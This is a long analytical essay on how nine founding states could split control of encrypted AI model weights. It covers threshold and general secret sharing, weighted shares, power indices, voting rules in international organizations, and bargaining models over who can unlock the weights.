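A plain threshold counts shares without regard to who holds them. Under a 6-of-9 rule, the Five Eyes and one other founder can unlock the weights just as a more mixed group of six can. The founders could instead list the groups that may unlock the weights, and cryptography can enforce any such list as long as adding members to a permitted group always leaves it permitted.

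The list is the *access structure*, and it must be *monotone*, meaning that if it includes a group, it also includes every larger group containing it. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, find it hard to imagine a meaningful scheme without this property. A group can always ignore an extra share, so no scheme could let six founders unlock the weights but stop them when a seventh joins. For the same reason, a founder can oppose a request only by withholding its share, which has no effect if the others can unlock the weights without it.

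Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987 how to share a key under any monotone access structure. Their method splits the key separately for each authorized group, so that all its members must contribute. Benaloh and Leichter simplified this by writing the access rule as a formula of "and", "or" and threshold operations, then passing the key down through it. At an "or", every branch receives the same value. At an "and", the branches receive random numbers that add up to the value. At a threshold, they receive Shamir shares of the value.

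### Three rules built from shares

The easiest way to favor one holder is to give it several shares. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) uses the example of a company vault that opens with five shares. The owner has five shares, each manager three and each shift leader one, so the vault can be opened by the owner alone, by two managers, or by one manager and two shift leaders.

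In the nine-founder example, suppose the United States holds four shares and every other founder holds one, with a threshold of nine out of 12. The other eight founders together are one share short, and the United States needs five of them to reach the threshold. This is the 6-of-9 rule with the added condition that the United States must be one of the six.

Some rules cannot be implemented with weighted shares. Benaloh and Leichter prove this for a rule such as "the United States with the United Kingdom, or Japan with Germany". If the threshold is t, the first pair has at least t shares, so one of its members has at least t/2. The same is true of the second pair. Those two states together have at least t shares, so they can unlock the model weights, although the rule does not allow it.

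A compulsory share creates a veto more directly. Simmons (1991), in *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, imagines a treaty under which an action requires the United States and at least two of its three allies. To split the toy key of 7, again with arithmetic modulo 13, the dealer draws a random number, say 11, and gives it to the United States. The rest of the key is 9, because 11 + 9 = 20, which is 7 modulo 13. The dealer splits this 9 among the allies with the line 9 + 3x, giving them 12, 2 and 5. Any two allies can recover the 9, but even all three learn nothing about the key without the American number. The United States cannot act with only one ally.

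The third rule sets a quota for each bloc. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), Simmons, who worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, considers a treaty that requires two American and two Soviet controllers to approve an action. The dealer splits the key into two numbers that add up to it, one for each country, and then splits each number among that country's controllers so that any two of them can recover it. All the American controllers and one Soviet controller together still cannot act.

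Weighted shares cannot reproduce this rule either. Suppose each side has three controllers, each American holds *a* shares, each Russian holds *b*, and the threshold is *t*. Three Americans and one Russian must fall short, as must one American and three Russians, so 3*a* + *b* < *t* and *a* + 3*b* < *t*. Adding these and halving gives 2*a* + 2*b* < *t*, so two from each side would also fall short, although the rule allows them to act.

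Each controller in such a scheme has to keep only one share secret, as Simmons notes in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*. The method extends to more parties. If any two of three countries should be enough, the dealer replaces the sum at the top with a 2-of-3 threshold.

### What richer rules cost

The general method of Ito, Saito and Nishizeki can require many shares. Under a 6-of-9 rule, each founder belongs to 56 groups of six and would need 56 shares, compared with one in Shamir's scheme. Simmons calls the method more an existence proof than a practical construction. Tochikubo proposes versions that need fewer shares in *Efficient Secret Sharing Schemes Realizing General Access Structures*.

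Storage is hardly a concern for nine founders. Whatever the rule, no founder can belong to more than 70 groups that satisfy it with no member to spare, and 70 shares of 32 bytes take up about two kilobytes. With 30 holders, the limit rises to over 77 million shares each. Benaloh and Leichter give far shorter formulas for many rules, but show that most access structures for large groups remain unmanageable even with their method.

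Another drawback of large weights is that a holder with a weight of 10,000 would need 10,000 ordinary shares. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) builds on a scheme by Garg and colleagues that avoids this. Each holder has a prime number whose length in bits equals the holder's weight. The holder's share is the remainder when the dealer divides a padded version of the key by that prime. Remainders from several primes identify any number smaller than the product of the primes. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The product's length in bits is roughly the sum of the primes' lengths, so a group can recover the key once its combined weight is large enough.

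Shehata and colleagues add proofs that the dealer issued correct shares. For Ethereum, a blockchain that weights participants by the money they deposit, they estimate up to 20 times less communication than with unweighted schemes. However, the scheme needs a gap between the weight needed to recover the key and the weight below which a group learns nothing. At a common security level, the gap is more than 256 bits. Enlarging the weights until no group of founders had a total weight in the gap would make a four-share holding at least as long as four ordinary shares, so the nine founders would save nothing.

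*Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) instead rounds large weights down to small whole numbers of shares. Ensuring that any group with less than a third of the weight has less than half the shares takes at most 4n/3 shares for n holders, or 12 for nine. For 42,920 participants in the Algorand blockchain, 293 shares were enough. But rounding makes the quota approximate, since a group with 40% of the weight might hold half the shares. *Swiper* restores an exact quota by having honest holders vote first and contribute their shares only after the vote passes. Colluding holders would skip the vote, so only the approximate quota limits them.

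### Bloc quotas and the vetoes they create

The founders could require at least three of the Five Eyes and at least two of the other four. A 7-of-9 threshold already guarantees this mix, because any seven holders must include at least three from the first group and two from the second, but the quota requires only five holders. The founders could also keep the 6-of-9 threshold and require at least two of the six to come from outside the Five Eyes.

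The table compares these rules using the earlier probabilities of collusion and withholding, first with all nine founders independent and then with the Five Eyes acting as a unit.

| Rule | Improper attempt succeeds, all independent | Request fails, all independent | Improper attempt succeeds, Five Eyes as a unit | Request fails, Five Eyes as a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 1.2 in a million | 0.83% | 0.19% | 5.0% |
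| 7 of 9 | 2.6 in 100 million | 5.3% | 0.014% | 5.4% |
| 3 of the Five Eyes and 2 of the other four | 16 in a million | 1.2% | 0.014% | 5.4% |
| 6 of 9, including 2 of the other four | 1.1 in a million | 1.0% | 0.014% | 5.4% |

If the Five Eyes act as a unit, the last three rules are equally good, and all are much safer than plain 6-of-9. If the founders are independent, the combined rule in the last row reduces access very little, whereas 7-of-9 reduces it much more, and the quota without an overall threshold is worse than plain 6-of-9 on both safety and access. The combined rule is therefore the best hedge for founders who suspect a bloc. It requires one extra share for each of the other four founders.

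The combined rule also makes blocking easier. Under the plain 6-of-9 rule, four holders are needed to block a release, but under the combined rule any three of the four states outside the Five Eyes can do it. Some veto of this kind is unavoidable, because if the Five Eyes cannot release the weights alone, the other four can block a release by all refusing.

Weighted shares could shift this power but not remove it. If each of the other four holders had two shares and the threshold were seven of 13, the Five Eyes could neither release the weights nor block a release on their own. No plain threshold for nine holders can achieve this. However, the other four could then release the weights or block a release without the Five Eyes.

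A rule that requires any two of three blocs stops each bloc from releasing the weights or blocking their release alone, provided the founders have drawn the blocs correctly. Suppose they divide themselves by region into North America (the United States and Canada), Europe (the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands) and the Asia-Pacific (Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea), and require two holders from each of two regions. No region could then do either alone, but the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could release the weights without anyone else, and so could the four founders outside the Five Eyes. If the real alliances include states from different regions, this rule is much more dangerous than plain 6-of-9, which always requires six states.

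### A state's weight and its power

A state's influence is not proportional to its shares. Suppose three states hold 50, 49 and 1 shares and the threshold is 51. The first state can unlock the weights with either of the others, but the other two cannot unlock them without it. The state with 49 shares therefore has no more influence than the state with one.

*Power indices* measure this influence by counting how often a state is the *pivotal holder*, whose share turns an insufficient group into a sufficient one. A state's *Banzhaf index* is the number of groups of other holders for which it is pivotal, divided by the sum of these numbers for all holders. In the example, the first state is pivotal for three groups (the second state, the third, and both together) and each of the others is pivotal for one, so their indices are 60%, 20% and 20%. Macmillan's *Suggested Readings* notes that Banzhaf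 used the index in 1965 to show that weighted voting on a county board in New York was unfair.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the other standard index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). The *Shapley–Shubik index* is the chance that a holder is pivotal if all n holders join one by one in random order:

φᵢ = Σ t!(n − t − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every group for which holder i is pivotal and t is the size of that group before i joins. In the example, the first state is pivotal in four of the six possible orders and each of the others in one, giving 67%, 17% and 17%.

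The two indices differ more widely when the United States has four of 12 shares and the threshold is nine. It then holds 33% of the shares, but its Banzhaf index is 25% and its Shapley–Shubik index is 44%. Leech explains in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* that the Shapley–Shubik formula counts very small and very large groups more heavily. Here the United States is pivotal for every large group because none can unlock the model weights without it.

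Leech tested both indices against evidence of who really controlled a sample of British companies and found that Banzhaf's fitted much better. He also reports the sociologist James Coleman's criticism that the Shapley–Shubik index treats a decision as a fixed prize for the winners to divide, whereas most decisions have consequences that nobody can divide. Releasing a model has indivisible consequences, which favors the Banzhaf index, although a state that sells its cooperation is seeking a prize.

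Neither index accounts for alliances or preferences, so neither can predict how often a founder will decide the outcome. They are more useful for finding mistakes in a rule. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* describes such a mistake in the early Council of the European Economic Community. Luxembourg had one vote, decisions needed 12, and every other member had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never change a result.

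### Two rules for the same weights

Forethought's proposal has separate rules for votes and for the key. The United States receives 52% of the project's equity and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is for countries that comply with the project's limits on training, and 23% is for sale to new members. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get no votes. In the main text, major decisions, including deployment and the release of weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States can veto any major decision because everyone else has at most 48% of the votes.

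Decrypting the weights, however, takes any six founders. If the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes, six of them have about 11% of the votes. If the American veto blocked their proposal to deploy a model, those six could still decrypt its weights.

A coalition could also win a vote and still be unable to decrypt the weights. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision and omits the condition about founders. The United States could win such a vote with the support of non-founding members alone. Four founders with less than 8% of the votes could then withhold their key shares and keep the weights locked. MacAskill does not say whether equity without voting rights counts toward the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and it did not count, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions by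 itself, but would still need five partners to decrypt anything.

A treaty can oblige states to contribute their shares or withhold them, but the key rule determines which groups of states can actually unlock the weights. In ordinary times the founders would probably respect the vote, since breaking it would damage their relations and invite retaliation. In a crisis serious enough for them to ignore it, what they can do depends on the key rule. The groups that can win a vote to unlock the weights should therefore be the same groups that can unlock them. If the key rule is looser than the treaty's voting rule, a group that loses the vote may still be able to unlock the weights. If it is stricter, a group that loses may be able to prevent the unlocking by withholding its shares.

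To make the rules match, the founders first have to decide whether they want an American veto on decryption. Requiring the American share plus five of the others' eight shares would provide one. This would still prevent the United States from taking the model for itself, as MacAskill intended. But the others would lose their guarantee of access over an American objection, which the events of June 2026 gave them reason to want. If the founders prefer that guarantee, they should remove the American veto from votes on decryption.

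Matching the main text exactly would be awkward. The United States and five other founders have only about 61% of the votes, so non-founding members would also need shares, weighted by their equity, and the founders would have to reshare the key after each sale of equity. A simpler solution is to let only the founders vote on decryption, with one vote each.

MacAskill would also give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centers. If each could use them alone, the United States could stop six other founders from running an unlocked model there, though not from copying it elsewhere. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, he concedes that the United States might reject this arrangement. As an alternative, he suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy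 only its own, so the United States could not disable the chips of the other six.

Creating the key could expose the founders' disagreements about vetoes before they sign anything. *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes* (Ingemarsson and Simmons, 1991) describes a method that needs no trusted dealer. Each founder chooses a random number, and the key is the sum of all nine numbers, so at first every founder has a veto. Each founder then splits its number among groups of other founders that it trusts to act in its place. For a 6-of-9 rule, all nine would split their numbers with that threshold, and each could add up the pieces it receives to form a single share. A founder that expected to keep a veto would refuse to split its number, and the others would find out before encrypting the weights.

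## Majority and veto rules in international organizations

Governments have often argued over vetoes, and some of the rules they agreed on have lasted more than seventy years. Each rule sets how much support a decision needs, and therefore how small a group can block it. The nine founders face the same choice, although none of these rules controls a decryption key.

The table covers five organizations that still use their rules. It also includes Intelsat, the model for Forethought's proposal, under its 1964 agreement.

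| Organization | Rule | Smallest groups that can block | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF), major decisions | 85% of total voting power | The United States, or any group with more than 15% | Same as voting no |
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 members, with no permanent member against | Any one of the five permanent members, or any seven members | Not a veto, but adds nothing toward the nine |
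| Council of the EU, most laws | 15 of 27 states, with 65% of the population | Four states with more than 35% of the population, or any 13 states | Same as voting no |
| NATO | Consensus of all 32 members | Any one member | Silence counts as consent |
| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Majority of those present and voting | Half of those voting | Ignored |
| Intelsat in 1964, important decisions | American votes plus 12.5% | The United States, or other members with more than about 27% | Same as voting no |

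If the founders copied only the fractions, the IAEA's rule would give a threshold of five of nine, the Security Council's six, the IMF's eight and NATO's nine. These precedents differ too much to settle the number, so the reasons governments chose these rules are more useful than the fractions.

### Majorities that protect one member's veto

The IMF lends to countries in financial crisis and weights votes mainly by how much each member contributes. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), so it can veto any decision that needs 85%. Approving a loan takes only half the votes, and no member can block a loan alone.

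*A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (Gold, 1976), written by the Fund's general counsel, describes the bargain that produced the 85% threshold. Amendments and some other decisions then required 80% of the votes, and the United States had 20.75%. Oil exporters wanted a larger share, which meant a smaller one for the industrial countries. The United States accepted a cut to 19.96%, which would have left the other members with just over 80% and ended its veto. In return, the members raised the required majority to 85%.

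This also made blocking easier for everyone else. As Gold points out, any group with more than 15% of the votes could now block a decision, just as the United States could. If the nine founders wanted an American veto, they could avoid this side effect by making the American share compulsory, which would not reduce the number of other founders needed to block.

The American voting share at the IMF is now about one and a half points above 15%. The quota increase members approved in 2023 would not change voting shares, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Congress had not authorized the increase by December 2025, and the IMF still listed the old American quota in October 2026.

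Intelsat's voting rules protected American power but also limited it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that votes were based on each member's expected use of the satellites, estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its support. For fourteen kinds of important decision, however, it needed partners with another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least some European members had to agree.

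For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The three non-European allies could then supply it alone, so the European countries could delay such a decision but not stop it permanently.

A key threshold cannot drop automatically after 60 days, because a share works the same way on any date. The founders could get a similar effect by giving a trustee a tenth share to publish once a request had waited 60 days. Only five founders would then need to contribute. But the trustee could hand over the share on the first day. Once published, the share would lower the threshold for every later request until the founders reshared the key.

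The 1964 agreement was also temporary. It required the members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this in exchange for a quick start on favorable terms. The founders of a custody arrangement might want a similar deadline for reconsidering the threshold. A deadline would only oblige states to negotiate, however, and the old key shares would still work if the talks failed.

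### Majorities that keep a few large members in check

The drafters of the UN Charter expected five powers to remain central to keeping the peace and gave each a veto, as United Nations' *Voting System* explains. They also had to decide how many votes a decision would need in the Security Council, which had eleven members in 1945. According to a history of the talks by Russell, quoted in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, Britain and China proposed a two-thirds majority, while the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a simple majority of six votes. The British objected that with six votes the five permanent members would need only one elected member to join them. The Americans suggested seven as a compromise, which was close to what the British had asked for, since two thirds of eleven is 7.33.

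According to the United Nations, the Security Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, and the majority required for a decision rose from seven votes to nine. The five permanent members now need votes from four of the ten elected members to pass a decision, up from two of six. Seven elected members can block a decision if they all withhold their votes, but they seldom need to because a single permanent member can veto it.

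National ministers vote on EU laws in the Council of the European Union. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, about 80% of EU legislation needs the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the population. *New method of calculating a qualified majority*, from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, says this system replaced a table of weighted votes to make decisions easier and bring them closer to "one citizen - one vote".

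A population test alone would let the largest states block almost anything, since Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's people. A law therefore also passes if fewer than four states oppose it, even if its supporters represent less than 65% of the population.

The founders could adapt this override to the dispute over an American veto. The key rule could accept either the American share plus any five others, or the shares of all eight other founders. The United States would then need one other founder to block a request and five to unlock the weights. This access structure is monotone, so the method of Benaloh and Leichter can enforce it, with one extra share for each of the eight. Both sides would get less than they wanted, because the United States would not have an absolute veto and the others could override its objection only if they were unanimous.

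### One vote each, with and without a veto

According to NATO (2023), the alliance has made every decision by consensus since 1949 and takes no votes, even in its committees. Its founding treaty does not require consensus. *To Protect the Pledge* traces the practice to Article 5, under which the allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. A veto on significant policy lets each government protect its sovereignty, and few would let a majority commit them to war.

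Consensus requires only that no government objects to a proposal, even if some do not support it. Under the *silence procedure*, a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. During the Kosovo conflict, Greece was plainly uncomfortable with going to war against Serbia but chose not to object, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*. The Greek government would have faced a much harder choice if the rule had required every member to approve explicitly.

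The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities to detect diversion to weapons, is at the other extreme. Under the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, each member of its Board has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority of those present and voting. Decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority. Two thirds of the Board's 35 members, or 24, must be present for a quorum, so twelve members can block any decision by staying away.

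Such a low threshold is tolerable partly because the statute already controls who sits on the Board and favors the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Governments have fought over the seats rather than the threshold. A history of the Board by the Vienna research center VCDNP (2026) covers proposals to change its composition from 1977 into the 1980s, and describes one round of talks under the heading "Consultations Without End".

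The IAEA Board's decisions also pass through another body before they have much force. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) covers the later referral. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but any permanent member can veto them. A mistaken majority vote is therefore less dangerous at the Board than it would be among six founders holding six shares, who would need nobody else to act on their decision.

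### Theories of the best majority

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the standard account of how to choose a voting rule. As the required majority rises, a member can expect less harm from decisions that others impose, but reaching agreement takes more time and effort. The time and effort grow fastest near unanimity, because each remaining member can demand concessions in return for its consent. The best majority minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement. It need not be half, and it can differ from one kind of decision to another.

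Buchanan and Tullock's model resembles a calculation of the expected loss from improper releases and denied requests, but two of its assumptions fit custody badly. One is that voters do not know which side of future votes they will be on, so they can agree on a rule that is good on average. The states founding a custody arrangement know a good deal about which side they will be on. For example, a state that hosts half the computing power and leads in AI needs guaranteed access less than New Zealand does.

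The other assumption, that unanimity eliminates the harm from imposed decisions, holds only if everyone affected has a vote. If nine governments unanimously released a dangerous model, most of the people at risk would live in other countries. Requiring more of the nine to agree protects outsiders only to the extent that at least one government shares their concerns.

Buchanan and Tullock also concentrate on the harm from action, but the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) counted blocked decisions as well. He asked which rule makes a member least likely to lose, whether because others impose something it opposes or block something it wants. If every member is equally likely to be for or against, the answer is a simple majority. With nine founders voting independently, each would lose 36% of the time at 5-of-9, 39% at 6-of-9, 45% at 7-of-9 and 50% under unanimity. Moving from five to six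 therefore adds only about three percentage points. But Rae's criterion treats an unwanted release and an unwanted refusal as equally bad, which few founders would accept.

A different argument appears to favor something close to two thirds. When a group chooses among several options, majority voting can go in circles, with each option losing to another. In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff show when a larger majority prevents this. They represent each policy as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each issue. Voters prefer policies closer to their own favorite, and the density of favorites is concave, which roughly means that opinion is thickest in the middle and does not split into separate camps. The average of all the favorites is then a policy that no alternative can defeat, provided that defeating it takes more than

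1 − [d/(d + 1)]ᵈ

of the votes. This is 50% for one issue, 56% for two and 58% for three. However many issues there are, it never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, which is where the 64% comes from.

The proof assumes a large population with a smooth spread of opinion. Nine governments are not such a population, and 6-of-9 can produce voting cycles even though it exceeds 64%. Suppose the founders must choose one use for an unlocked model: cyber defense, medical research or commercial licensing. Three founders rank them in that order. Three prefer research, then licensing, then defense. The last three prefer licensing, then defense, then research. Six founders prefer defense to research, six prefer research to licensing, and six prefer licensing to defense, so whichever use they adopt, six of them would vote to replace it. A threshold of seven rules out a cycle among three options.

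A vote on whether to unlock the weights has only two options, so majority preferences cannot form a circle. The 64% result therefore does not support a two-thirds threshold for the key. The founders should worry about circles when they vote on conditions of use, and they can avoid them by fixing the agenda or requiring seven votes.

Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli ask a question closer to custody in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006). No court or police force can make a sovereign state carry out a decision it voted against. It will comply only if refusing would cost it more in lost cooperation later. In a simple version of this reasoning, let c be what compliance costs an outvoted state, V the value of continued cooperation in each later period, and δ the weight the state gives to the next period relative to the present one. It complies if

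c ≤ δV/(1 − δ)

A state with δ = 0.9 would accept a loss of up to nine times V, while one with δ = 0.5 would accept no more than V. If states are too impatient, or cooperation is worth too little to them, majority rule breaks down. Unanimity still works because no state has to carry out a decision it opposed. In Maggi and Morelli's model, unanimity is the best rule over a wide range of conditions, which would explain why so many organizations use it.

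Key custody removes much of this problem when the key rule matches the voting rule. If six founders vote to unlock and six key shares are enough, the other three do not have to do anything and cannot undo the result by refusing to comply. The argument for unanimity therefore does not apply to unlocking itself.

The inequality applies whenever a decision needs cooperation from members that were outvoted. If the treaty let five founders approve a request but the key needed six shares, at least one founder that had not voted for the request would have to contribute its share, and whether it did would depend on the inequality. Promises about how to use the model afterwards also depend on it. These promises are weakest after readable weights are released, because a state that already has a copy may see little value in cooperating further with the other founders.

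### Which rules states choose, and whether they cause deadlock

Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of more than 200 intergovernmental organizations. They distinguish unanimity, majority rule and weighted voting, and argue that governments balance control over an organization's decisions against its ability to act and its members' willingness to comply. The variety of rules in their data supports the idea that no single majority suits every purpose. But the data cannot identify the best threshold for a key, because states choose rules to suit the members' power and interests as well as the task.

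Majority voting is associated with less deadlock, as expected. Thomas Sommerer and colleagues (2022) found that, among 30 international organizations from 1980 to 2011, those that used majority voting more produced more decisions. Heiner Schulz and Thomas König (2000) found that EU laws passed faster under qualified majority than under unanimity, and that involving the European Parliament slowed them down. Neither study shows how much of the difference comes from the voting rule, because governments may accept majority voting mainly on subjects where they expect to agree, and those subjects would have produced less deadlock under either rule.

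A formal voting rule can also affect decisions when no one uses it. According to Forethought, most decisions under Intelsat's interim agreement were unanimous, even though the United States needed only a few partners to win a vote. A member that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to settle beforehand, so counting close votes would underestimate the effect of a threshold. The IMF's 85% rule has the opposite effect on bargaining, since it has let the US Congress hold up changes that nearly every other member had agreed to.

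### Where a key differs from a vote

Member governments can usually replace a decision with a later resolution, delay implementing it or ignore it, and those that dislike a decision often do less than it asks. These informal checks supplement the formal majority and protect organizations from their own mistakes. Once six founders have combined their shares and rebuilt the key, there is nothing left for governments to delay or ignore. A founder that copies an organization's majority rule therefore gets the formal threshold without the checks that made it acceptable. The comparison works better for secure hardware that requires fresh approval for each session.

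A vote also takes place at a meeting, with an agenda and advance notice. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require at least 72 hours' notice of a meeting unless the Board has already fixed the date. Six founders who wanted to unlock the weights secretly would not give notice, and the other three might learn of it only afterward.

Voting rules differ most in how they treat abstention. In a routine IMF vote, abstentions are not counted, so fewer votes in favor are enough. In the Security Council, Article 27 of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but in practice a permanent member that abstains does not veto. In January 2020 the Council passed Resolution 2504, on aid deliveries to Syria, with eleven votes in favor. Four of the five permanent members abstained, which had happened on only three earlier adopted resolutions, according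 to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*. A permanent member's absence need not block a resolution either. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in June 1950 when the Council authorized help for South Korea, and the United Nations covers absence alongside abstention in its record of how the Council has applied the concurring-votes requirement.

If the UN Security Council's literal voting rule were applied to unlocking a file, it would require nine key shares, including those of all five permanent members. Resolution 2504 would have failed under this rule despite having eleven shares, because some permanent members abstained. Cryptography has no equivalent of abstaining, since a missing share counts as withheld whatever the reason.

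Suppose five of the nine founders favor a request, one opposes it and three abstain. Under a rule requiring two thirds of the votes cast, the request passes with five of six votes, or 83%. Under a 6-of-9 key threshold, it fails because only five founders provide their shares. The next table shows how abstentions reduce the number of votes needed to pass a request but not the number of key shares needed.

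| Founders abstaining | Votes needed, two thirds of votes cast | Shares needed, 6-of-9 key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose that each founder independently has a 70% chance of supporting a request, a 20% chance of abstaining and a 10% chance of opposing it. The vote passes 95% of the time, but the founders who support the request have enough shares only 73% of the time. With a threshold of five, they would have enough 90% of the time. Founders who adopted two thirds because it had worked well in other organizations would therefore get a much stricter rule than they expected, especially for controversial requests on which many governments prefer to abstain.

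The treaty could oblige abstaining founders to contribute their shares once a vote has passed. An abstention would then no longer count against the decision, provided those governments complied. This would also remove much of the reason for abstaining, since a minister who has supplied part of the key cannot easily tell the public that the country took no part.

Copying NATO's silence procedure would be riskier. For silence to count as consent, someone else must already hold the silent founder's share so they can use it when the deadline passes, and they could also use it earlier.

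## Bargaining by a holder whose share is needed

A founder that has no objection to a request can still withhold its share until the others give it money, chips or support on an unrelated matter. How much it can get depends mainly on whether the others could unlock the weights without it.

### Dividing the value of an unlocked model

Suppose unlocking the weights is worth one unit, which the holders can divide however they like, and a group with too few shares to unlock them gets nothing. A division is *stable* if no group could do better by unlocking the weights without the other holders and keeping the whole unit. The *core* is the set of all stable divisions.

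With a 3-of-3 threshold, no smaller group can unlock the weights, so every division of the payoff is stable, meaning it is in the core. This includes a division that gives one holder 98% and the others 1% each, because those two would get nothing without the first.

With a 2-of-3 threshold, no division is stable. If holders A, B and C take a third each, A and B can drop C and take half each. C can then offer B 60% and keep 40%, which leaves A with nothing. A can respond by offering C half, and so on. The rebidding would stop only if every pair already received at least one unit between them:

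a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1

Adding these and halving gives a + b + c ≥ 1.5, but there is only one unit to divide.

*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) states that if no holder has a veto, no division of the benefits is stable (the core is empty). If some holders have a veto, a division is stable only if they get everything. The paper also gives the smallest outside payment that would keep all n holders together, which is n/m − 1 times the value of unlocking the weights. For both 2-of-3 and 6-of-9, that is half the value. Without such a payment, six of nine founders could still unlock the weights, but nobody could predict which six would share the benefits.

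If one holder refuses, the others lose the whole joint gain under 3-of-3 and none of it under 2-of-3. The *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a joint gain, equals the Shapley–Shubik index in this game and does not reflect this difference. When holders join in random order, the pivotal holder is the third to join under 3-of-3 and the second under 2-of-3. All three holders are equally likely to be in the pivotal position, so each has a value of one third under both thresholds.

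### Delay and unequal patience

The most widely used model of bargaining in legislatures, by David Baron and John Ferejohn, adds time. A holder chosen at random proposes a division. If at least m holders accept, including the proposer, they unlock the weights. Otherwise the value shrinks to a fraction δ of what it was, and another randomly chosen holder proposes. If the holders are identical, each expects 1/n from a new round and will accept δ/n now. The proposer buys m − 1 shares at that price and keeps

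1 − δ(m − 1)/n

For a simple majority, this becomes 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n), the formula in the 2011 notes on the model, *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*.

With δ = 0.9, a proposer under 2-of-3 gives one partner 30%, keeps 70% and leaves the third holder with nothing. Under 3-of-3, the proposer gives each partner 30% and keeps 40%. Raising m therefore increases how many partners the proposer must compensate, but not how much each of them receives.

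Holders' expected portions change if some can wait longer than others. A founder with powerful models of its own loses less from a delay than one without, so its δ is higher. Under unanimity, the bargaining model gives each holder an expected portion proportional to 1/(1 − δᵢ). If the United States has a δ of 0.99 and the other eight founders have 0.9, then under 9-of-9 the United States can expect 56% of the value and each of the others 5.6%.

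*Players' Patience and Equilibrium Payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn Model* (Kawamori 2005) finds that when agreement need not be unanimous, a less patient player gets more, provided that all players are fairly patient and have similar chances of proposing. Each player's expected portion is then proportional to 1/δᵢ, where δᵢ is that player's discount factor. Under 6-of-9, the United States, as the most patient holder, can expect 10.2% and each of the others 11.2%. Patience is a slight disadvantage because a patient holder asks for more, and proposers can get the share they need from someone else.

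Making a holder's share compulsory restores its bargaining advantage. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) finds that committee members without a veto get nothing in equilibrium. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the result depends on how much members discount later payoffs. If unlocking requires the American share and five of the other eight, and all nine founders have the same discount factor δ, the United States can expect 35% of the value when δ is 0.9 and 83% when δ is 0.99.

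Real bargaining takes longer than bargaining in the model, where holders accept the first offer under any threshold. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, reported in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, people were more likely to reject an offer under unanimity than under majority rule, which caused more costly delay. *Veto power in committees* reports an experiment in which committees with a veto player took longer to decide, and the other members were much more willing to compromise than the veto player.

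Lower thresholds have a different weakness because they give power to whoever writes the proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) considers a group that divides a benefit over several rounds while one member makes every proposal. Under a threshold of m below n, that member can get its favorite outcome in at most n/(n − m) rounds, rounded up to a whole number. That is at most three rounds under 6-of-9, five under 7-of-9 and nine under 8-of-9. Founders with a 6-of-9 threshold should therefore not let one state draft every request.

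### How absences and blocs create a veto

A 6-of-9 threshold leaves three spare shares. If three founders refuse a request or are offline, each of the remaining six is pivotal and can bargain as if the rule were unanimity. The next table gives the chance that a particular founder is pivotal, meaning that exactly m − 1 of the other eight are willing to contribute, assuming they decide independently.

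| Threshold | Spare shares | Founder is pivotal, others 90% willing | Founder is pivotal, others 60% willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 0.5% | 23% |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 3.3% | 28% |
| 7 of 9 | 2 | 15% | 21% |
| 8 of 9 | 1 | 38% | 9% |
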